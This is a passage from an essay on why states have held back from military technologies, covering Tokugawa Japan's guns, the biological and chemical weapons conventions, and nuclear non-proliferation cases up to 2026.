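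Some lords also evaded the shogunate's limits on gun making. The lord of Sendai, a rich domain in the north, secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade in Kunitomo, one of the two main gun-making towns. He then set up a hidden gun works that operated until the nineteenth century, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, published by the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism.

### Peace and control

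The change was that people stopped fighting wars. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, won the decisive battle in 1600 and defeated his last enemies at Osaka in 1615. After the Amakusa uprising, Japan had no serious civil war for more than two centuries. The shogunate made lords spend alternate years in Edo and keep their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. It also expelled the Portuguese, confined the Dutch to an artificial island at Nagasaki, and from 1607 required gunsmiths at the main production centre to get its approval for orders.

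Japanese guns changed little in these years. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* notes that the matchlock remained the country's only type of handheld firearm until 1854. Western gunsmiths had meanwhile replaced the matchlock's smouldering cord, first with a flint and then with a percussion cap. The Japanese knew about the flintlock, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but they treated it as a curiosity.

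Historians disagree about whether peace or policy caused the decline of guns in Japan. The blogger lupusyonderboy quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made guns irrelevant, and Conrad Totman, who writes that they "went out of style because war ended". Alexander Astroth replies that the shogunate deliberately ended gun making.

Production in Sakai, the other main gun-making town, suggests that peace and gun rules both played a part. By Galindo García's figures, its gunsmiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, when few living people had fought in the civil wars. Much of the new demand came from farmers and hunters. Output then fell steeply, in two stages, after the shogunate tightened its rules on who could own a gun. If peace alone had been responsible, the decline should have come sooner. But peace made such rules easy to impose, because none of the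 shogunate's lords was fighting a war that he might lose for lack of guns.

### Rearmament

This arrangement depended on foreign powers staying away. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese reformers, and some began to teach Western gunnery. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 Western-type muskets, and by 1861 its contractors had produced 8,000, according to Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo.

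Those muskets were soon out of date too, because Western armies were changing to rifles. Hoya quotes an account of a contest held before a Japanese lord in 1865. Experts with matchlocks mostly missed a metal target 200 yards away, and their few hits barely marked it. An eleven-year-old boy with an American rifle then drove every bullet halfway into the metal.

Between 1862 and 1867 the shogunate reorganised its own forces around rifle units, with conscripts making up half the men. It could not afford to rearm the whole country, so it had to let the lords arm themselves, which it had tried to prevent for two centuries. The Satsuma domain alone bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki. The new weapons were used in a civil war, not to fight off foreigners (Romanchev 2024). In 1868 Satsuma and its allies overthrew the shogunate. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the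 Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that military reform and new technology helped speed its collapse.

The government that had kept the peace fell only fifteen years after Perry arrived. Japan is Dafoe's main example of what military competition does, and the events of those years support his argument well, although the pressure took more than two hundred years to arrive.

### Was it restraint?

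Guns meet the first two tests of a genuine case, because they were clearly within Japan's reach and were useful in the wars of the sixteenth century and again in the 1860s. But the Japanese did not decline them. The shogunate kept its own guns and limited other people's for political reasons. Governments have long tried to keep their rivals from arming, and doing so has little to do with restraint.

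A better case might be the improvements that Japan passed up, such as the flintlock. Japanese gunsmiths could probably have copied it, as their predecessors had copied the matchlock. But an army with nobody to fight had little use for a faster or more reliable gun, and the shogun who received one in 1721 doesn't seem to have wanted the improvement badly. By the 1840s better guns offered an advantage, and several Japanese writers were calling for foreign weapons or foreign allies. The shogunate responded slowly, mainly because it was poor and afraid of its own lords.

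Lupusyonderboy defends the comparison with nuclear disarmament because Tokugawa Japan was almost a closed world, so disarming its warring houses was a little like disarming the world's great powers. But one house did this by defeating the others, taking their families hostage and then controlling their supply of weapons. No government today has that kind of power over both the United States and China, or over the companies building frontier AI in each.

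Perrin was right that a country can go for generations without improving a military technology and live well enough, as long as it has no serious enemies at home or abroad. Japan had a long lull in military competition. The shogunate enforced it at home, and distance and limited contact with other countries helped protect it. Perrin claimed much more than this, but the lords of Tokugawa Japan never agreed among themselves to do without a useful weapon, and Sendai's hidden gun works suggests that some of them would have broken such an agreement.

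## Why did states renounce biological and chemical weapons?

Unlike Japan's lords, modern governments have agreed with one another to give up whole classes of weapon, including some that they already held in quantity. They did so in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological convention from the day it took effect, and nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories. Under the chemical convention, international inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed every weapon they declared, though Syria had not declared everything.

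### Nixon gives up germs and keeps gas

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that these weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (U.S. State Department, 1969), limited future work to defence but allowed research into offensive methods where defenders needed to understand them.

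In the same order, Nixon promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, but he kept them because the army thought it might need them to deter other countries or to strike back. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

Public protest explains much of the timing. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers. In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected criticism of the programmes, which the Vietnam War was already increasing, to grow further. In October the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, backed a panel of scientists who wanted to end the biological programme, and urged Nixon to publicise the decision widely. Nixon enjoyed the credit for the decision, and had Henry Kissinger, his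 national security adviser, tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have done it. But protesters also objected to tear gas and herbicides, which Nixon kept, so protest can't explain why he gave up biological weapons in particular.

Military doubts better explain the US decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969. Germs take time to make people ill, and the weather affects where they go, so a commander could not count on them to win a battle. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger papers arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use. By November even Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to keep only research and testing for defence and to guard against technological surprise.

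The United States also had a substitute for biological weapons in its nuclear arsenal, which few countries could copy. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against America, he would answer with nuclear weapons. Meselson and others also argued that America was developing biological weapons that poorer countries could copy, an argument Bill Joy later admired.

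Some American officers clearly saw a use for biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, which discusses a history of the US programme by Ed Regis, points out that Nixon ended it just as 25 years of effort had succeeded. In 1964 a retired head of the programme had said that germs could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Still, a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could do without them, which makes this a real case of restraint but not a severe test of it.

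The United States destroyed its stocks within about three years. Nixon's order was sincere, but in 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had disobeyed it by keeping a small supply of germs and toxins.

### A convention without inspections

Diplomats had negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together until 1969, when Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Only Canada had supported the British draft before Nixon endorsed it. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or pass them to anyone else.

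The Biological Weapons Convention gives no one the right to inspect a member's laboratories. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in their study of Nixon's decision, say that the draft had no such provisions. Either way, the United States could accept a treaty it could not verify because it had already decided to give up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

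The Soviet Union, by contrast, massively expanded the biological weapons programme it had run since 1928. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The new programme had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the history Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Several factories were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The weapons could not have reached the United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the likely targets were in Europe and China.

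The West got its first strong hint of the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax accidentally released from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In October 1989 the director of one of the main institutes defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders and officials privately pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed.

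In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. That September Russia agreed to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that under Vladimir Putin senior officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

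### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that America still had a secret offensive programme. They meant to mislead Soviet scientists, and the White House did not learn of the deception until 1971. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that America was cheating. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty.

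Zilinskas gives more weight to interests inside the Soviet Union. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and its leading scientists promised new weapons to get support for genetic engineering. Generals and arms officials then had a large programme to protect.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If Moscow mainly feared American cheating, it was in something like an assurance game, and inspections of American laboratories might have persuaded it to stop. If its scientists and generals wanted the programme regardless, inspections could have detected it but would not have persuaded them to give it up. The second explanation seems more likely. In twenty years, Soviet intelligence never found an American programme, yet the Soviet one kept growing, and the officials who ran it urged Yeltsin to continue it after the Cold War ended.

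### What the broken treaty achieved

The convention did little to restrain the Soviet Union, but it forced the government to hide its weapons programme. A state can't threaten its enemies with a weapon it denies having, so secrecy removed most of the weapons' value as a deterrent. The convention also gave the United States and Britain a legal basis for their complaints after 1989. American and European aid later helped convert the programme's civilian facilities, which gave foreigners access to them. Leitenberg found that virtually nothing had spread from the programme to other countries.

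The treaty's effect elsewhere is harder to judge. Most members never wanted biological weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but had not ratified it when it built biological weapons in the 1980s.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived Soviet cheating largely because the cheating barely changed the balance of power. The United States still had its nuclear weapons and was about as safe as before. If germ weapons had seemed likely to win a war, the United States would probably have abandoned its restraint within weeks of discovering a Soviet programme with 65,000 staff.

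Members have since tried to add inspections. Biology is hard to inspect because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. A plant that makes vaccines can have much the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Wampler notes that in July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a protocol on monitoring because it doubted that the checks would work and feared they would put American defence research and company secrets at risk.

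Verification did not return to the agenda until 2022. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 a working group had provisionally agreed most of a report and had five working days in December to finish it. An Italian ambassador warned the group that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Even an agreed report might only lead to more talks, since delegates had not settled what a further group should discuss or whether any arrangements could be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they were also still divided over how far states may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology.

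### Gas in two world wars

Chemical weapons have a longer record of use. In 1899 many states promised not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, and their government argued that the promise did not cover this method. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the First World War, killing about 90,000 people and injuring around a million.

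The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them, so in practice they were promising only not to use them first. The US Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974. Italy and Japan both used gas against countries that could not retaliate with it. Italy had ratified the protocol by the time it gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937.

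In the Second World War, the major powers in Europe held large stocks of gas but, apart from a few small or disputed incidents, did not use them against each other's armies. Germany did not even use its nerve agents, which the Allies knew nothing about. This restraint did not extend beyond the battlefield, and the Nazis murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. Winston Churchill publicly warned in 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany gassed the Russians. In July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to consider using gas against Germany, and they advised against it, partly because Germany would do the same to Britain. Some German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies also had nerve agents.

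Other historians stress that gas was not very useful and armies were not ready for it. It slowed an advance, and soldiers on both sides had masks. The German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued that most officers disliked gas because it did not suit the way they planned to fight, so they neglected to train and equip their forces for it.

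Richard Price, another political scientist, proposed a third explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Soldiers have often condemned new weapons as cruel and then got used to them, as they did with the crossbow and the submarine. Gas was unusual because the condemnation lasted. Price traces this partly to the promise of 1899, which states made before anyone had an effective gas weapon. It did not prevent gas attacks in 1915, but opponents of gas could still cite and extend it. Leaders came to treat gas as a separate kind of weapon that needed special permission, whereas a general could order an artillery barrage on his own authority.

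Price's argument also complicates the other two explanations, deterrence and military unreadiness. Churchill threatened to answer gas with gas, but deterrence alone does not explain why states treated gas differently from high explosives, which nobody offered to give up if the enemy did. Armies may have been unready to use gas because their officers did not expect permission to use it. In Price's account, Europeans also felt the taboo less strongly when the victims were people they considered uncivilised, as in Ethiopia.

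### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All three explanations predict the same outcome for the European war, so it can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for cases in which the enemy could not retaliate, or in which gas would clearly have helped.

| Explanation | Who would use gas? | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | States whose enemies cannot reply in kind | The United States did not gas Japanese troops in 1945 |
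| Low value and unready armies | States with a clear use for gas and forces prepared for it | Gas would have worked well against Japanese troops in caves |
| Taboo | Few states, and those would hide or excuse it | Britain planned to gas a German invasion force in 1940 |

The war in the Pacific comes closest to a test of whether a taboo, rather than fear of retaliation, kept states from using gas. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against American forces, which were losing thousands of men to defenders dug into caves and tunnels. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using gas that May. The United States did not use gas, although it was burning Japanese cities and would soon drop two atomic bombs. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and had said that civilised opinion had outlawed it. This is good but not conclusive evidence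 of a taboo, because Japan could still have gassed America's Chinese allies, and the war ended before the planned invasion of Japan.

American policy after the war suggests that the taboo was weaker than Price's account might imply. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* records a briefing to President Eisenhower's National Security Council on how the policy had changed. In 1950 the policy was to use gas only in retaliation. From 1956 it was to use chemical and biological weapons whenever they would make the armed forces more effective, if the president agreed. But in practice the government was still hesitating over the weapons. The budget director had complained that the country was spending too much on them if it did not intend to use them, and too little if it did.

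Fear of retaliation explains Iraq's behaviour better than the taboo does. Iraq gassed Iranian troops from 1983 and its own Kurdish citizens in 1988, when neither could do much in return and other governments responded weakly. In 1991 it faced a coalition that included three nuclear powers, and did not use gas against it. Together, the cases suggest that fear of retaliation largely determines who is attacked with gas, while the taboo helps explain why even well-armed governments hesitate to use it on people who cannot retaliate.

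### How inspectors check for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans possession as well as use, and 193 states belong to it. By the time it opened, the great powers wanted the weapons much less. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991, just after a war against Iraq, which had chemical weapons, President George H. W. Bush pledged that the United States would give up the right to retaliate with them once the convention was in force.

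A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle relevant chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the stocks against the declaration, seal them and monitor their destruction. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Inspectors also visit civilian plants that make or use more than set amounts of these chemicals.

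A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of hiding something can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. The inspected state may shield unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, eleven years after the deadline. That completed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes declared by eight states, over nine tenths of which Russia and the United States had held. Each would have found it hard to keep destroying its own stock for twenty years without knowing that the other was doing the same, which inspectors verified.

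However, inspectors count only the weapons a government shows them. In 2018 someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons the year before.

### Syria and Ukraine

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes. To avoid them, Syria accepted a US-Russian plan to join the convention and give up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried most of the chemicals away for destruction in 2014, making this one of the fastest disarmaments by any state.

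Syria's air force went on using gas. OPCW investigators blamed it for several later attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Inspectors could not have removed all of the country's chlorine, because it has so many civilian uses. They also found gaps in Syria's declaration that it never explained. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW, so the OPCW's members voted to have the organisation itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in to look for what he had kept.

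The main issue in Ukraine is tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use it against rioters but forbids it as a method of warfare. A Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW made technical visits and published three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. The second confirmed that samples from the front in the Dnipropetrovsk region contained the tear gas CS, according to the OPCW's summary (2025).

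None of the visits determined who had used it. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes OPCW staff as saying their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* describes a stronger procedure that Ukraine could have used, in which a request for assistance leads straight to an investigation and then a majority vote on further help.

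Ukraine investigated one incident itself, with the OPCW's help. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says that in November 2026 the investigation became the first to link the tear gas to the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a pro-Russian Telegram channel's video of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care.

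Ukraine's own investigation blamed Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack, and the OPCW published the report at Ukraine's request. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the organisation judged that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, and that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication. Four months earlier, he had given the OPCW what he described as evidence of Ukrainian chemical attacks, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The Kremlin denies this.

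### Dispensable weapons, norms and inspection

Governments gave up these weapons mostly when they could do without them. Nixon's order is the clearest evidence, because it renounced biological weapons but kept chemical ones, although public opinion condemned both. The United States gave up chemical weapons two decades later, when its conventional forces had become so strong that it no longer needed to threaten chemical retaliation. Norms and treaties did not stop governments that badly wanted to use such weapons, as the Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian programmes show.

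Governments often keep weapons they don't need in storage for decades, because somebody may want them one day and no official gains much by getting rid of them. Norms against biological and chemical weapons helped overcome that inertia. They gave Nixon something to gain by disarming, and have since made the weapons awkward to own. Syria and Russia both denied using gas, whereas governments openly defend their use of bombs and artillery.

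Inspection mattered most for the large chemical stocks of the United States and Russia, because each could destroy its own while checking that the other did the same. It was less effective against hidden programmes. States sometimes disarm without inspection, as they did under the Biological Weapons Convention. They can take that risk when a rival would gain little by cheating, which was true of biological weapons largely because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons instead.

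## Why did most countries that considered nuclear weapons stop short?

Nuclear weapons are harder to give up than biological or chemical weapons because even a small nuclear arsenal may deter a superpower. Yet Maas estimates in his Verfassungsblog essay that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), one of the main datasets on the subject, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Another summary of the paper gives 16 launched programmes.

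Counts of the countries that considered nuclear weapons differ because researchers must decide what qualifies as considering them. One researcher may treat a physicist's feasibility study as a first step towards a bomb while another treats it as ordinary science, and governments rarely announce which it was. Even a well-documented programme can be hard to date. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that puts the start in 1973, while F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, put it in 1974. Researchers must also decide whether to include Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet weapons without having tried to build any.

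Bleek's figures are less encouraging than Maas's summary suggests. Fourteen of the 31 countries never got past exploring, and some of them may have found that they couldn't build a bomb. Most of the 17 that launched a programme succeeded, with ten getting the bomb. Not all of the other seven chose to stop. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled what they found of its later programme after the 1991 war.

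### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. According to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme*, South Africa's government decided to build a few bombs in 1974, when a coup in Portugal was about to end Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique. It feared attack by hostile neighbours with Soviet support, and it was increasingly isolated and could not count on anyone's help. Cuban troops began to build up in Angola the next year. By 1989 South Africa had six fairly simple bombs, similar to the one dropped on Hiroshima.

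South Africa's government meant its six bombs to draw in outside help, and did not expect to win a war with them. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes a three-stage strategy. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny having the weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States and perhaps other powers about them, hoping that those powers would step in. If they did not, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground.

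That strategy lost its purpose when the threat faded. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk took office in September 1989 and decided in November to dismantle the bombs. The CIA briefing *South Africa* (1993) repeats his explanation that regional threats had fallen. The timing also fits his wish to end South Africa's isolation, and the motive many people suspect, that his government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government.

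South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it allowed inspections. It joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 10 July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement that September. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, arrived in November, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). The list of nuclear material that South Africa had given them did not mention weapons.

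The inspectors compared the list with operating records from the enrichment plants. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the form a simple bomb needs, but neither creates nor destroys it, so the amount that went into a plant should equal the amount in its product and waste. According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA reported in September 1992 that it had found "apparent discrepancies" in these amounts at two plants, but no sign of a weapons programme. Such discrepancies can result from poor measurements of old waste as well as from hidden bomb material.

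De Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, and the IAEA added weapons experts to its team. According to South African History Online, officials gave the inspectors thousands of pages of documents, which the inspectors needed because the government had destroyed many of the programme's records. In August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled six bombs and an unfinished seventh. Inspectors had visited for more than a year before de Klerk's speech without learning of the bombs, so their success depended heavily on the government's decision to help. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* adds that nobody verified the end of the country's germ and gas programmes in this way.

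### Sweden

Sweden never built a bomb, although by the late 1950s it could probably have done so within several years. It had its own uranium, good engineers and an advanced aircraft industry. The historian Thomas Jonter's *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* (2016) describes how planners tied the military research to the civilian power programme. Swedish reactors would burn natural uranium and produce plutonium, which the armed forces could use if the politicians agreed.

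In 1954 Sweden's supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. Officers wanted about a hundred small ones, mainly to use against a Soviet invasion fleet and the ports it would sail from. Among the governing Social Democrats, the women's federation and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed the bomb, while other leading members wanted it. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards it but feared that the argument would split his party.

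In 1959 a party working group, with Olof Palme as its secretary, proposed a compromise. Sweden would put off the decision and do research only on how to protect itself from nuclear attack. Scientists could still do a good deal of relevant work, because studying what a bomb would do also teaches something about how to design one. But the delay gave opponents time to gain support. In 1957 more Swedes had favoured the bomb than opposed it, and a decade later opponents led by a wide margin. Officers had also realised that the bomb would compete with new aircraft for money. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, when few people were still asking for a bomb.

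Sweden was officially neutral and had no American guarantee, but it secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war. In a 1960 policy paper, the American government said it should be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. It also opposed a Swedish bomb and offered cheap enriched uranium, which made the plutonium-producing reactors less attractive.

Historians disagree about how far Swedish leaders relied on American help. Those leaders could reasonably assume that the United States would stop the Soviet Union from taking over Scandinavia, whether or not it had promised to. That helps explain why they felt Sweden could manage without the bomb. But they could already assume this in 1954, when Swedlund asked for one, so the quarrel among the Social Democrats better explains why Sweden waited.

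### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. Since Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, many people have called giving up the warheads a terrible mistake.

Moscow kept operational control and the launch codes for the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, so Ukraine had no working deterrent to give up. Ukrainians guarded the weapons, and Ukrainian engineers, who had built many of the missiles, might eventually have found a way to use them. Ukraine would then have had to maintain the warheads without Russian help, in a collapsing economy, while both Russia and the United States pressed it to give them up. Ukraine gave up a chance of becoming a nuclear power, and nobody knows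 how good that chance was. The promises it got in return did little to protect it once Russia was willing to break them.

### Allies, threats and sanctions

Allied protection is probably the best single explanation of why countries that could build the bomb did not. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, code each country by the threats it faced, its strength relative to its adversaries, and the protection its allies gave it. They argue that a country builds the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that its allies don't reliably protect it from. It must also be strong enough, or well enough protected, to survive until the bomb is ready, because its enemies have a reason to attack before then.

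West Germany and Japan fit this argument well, but Britain and France had American protection and built nuclear weapons anyway. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Protection therefore discourages a country from building nuclear weapons only to the extent that the country trusts it.

An ally can also press a country to forgo nuclear weapons by threatening to leave the alliance. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It dropped the purchase after the United States, its nuclear-armed protector, warned that the deal would endanger the whole relationship between the two countries.

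The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly as a threat. Countries that depend on American trade and aid are deterred from starting a nuclear programme, so the governments that suffer sanctions are mostly those that have already decided to bear them. Sanctions therefore rarely stop a programme that is already under way, which has given them a poor reputation. Stumpf thinks isolation can even backfire, and that it probably began to do so in South Africa when the United States cut off fuel for the country's reactors.

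Cost explains less, since South Africa built its bombs under sanctions and North Korea built them while much poorer than Sweden. Cost mattered in Sweden because the armed forces preferred to spend the money on something else and felt safe enough to do so.

### The treaty's bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea withdrew in January 2003, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History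 of Nuclear Proliferation*, and tested a bomb three years later.

It is hard to tell how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself restrains countries, because many, including Sweden and South Africa, joined after deciding that they didn't want the bomb. The treaty probably matters more for reassuring their neighbours. If two rivals are in an assurance game, where each would forgo the bomb if it trusted the other to do the same, regular inspections give them a reason for that trust. Argentina and Brazil, which had both worked on the technology, went further in 1991 and set up a joint agency to inspect each other.

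Inspection was weaker against governments that cheated. Iraq remained a member in good standing while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, because inspectors mostly visited sites it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

### A taboo on use

Norms also played a part, although the best-known one is against using nuclear weapons rather than acquiring them. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald asked why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain it, because the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam in the 1960s or Iraq in 1991, and neither had any to retaliate with. Tannenwald found that American leaders increasingly treated using the bomb as unthinkable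 rather than just unwise.

The nuclear taboo forbids using the weapons, not possessing them. A government can honour it for decades while keeping thousands of warheads, as the United States has. The taboo may still have made the bomb less attractive to other states, because a weapon is less useful to its owner if using it is unacceptable. But the taboo may be weak. In a 2015 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino about an imagined war with Iran, a majority of the Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear strike on a city if it would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

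### The treaty in 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the failure "disastrous for this regime". Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

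Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the first attacks. The IAEA had counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium there enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% that weapons need. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they now can't say what has become of it, and they don't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is.

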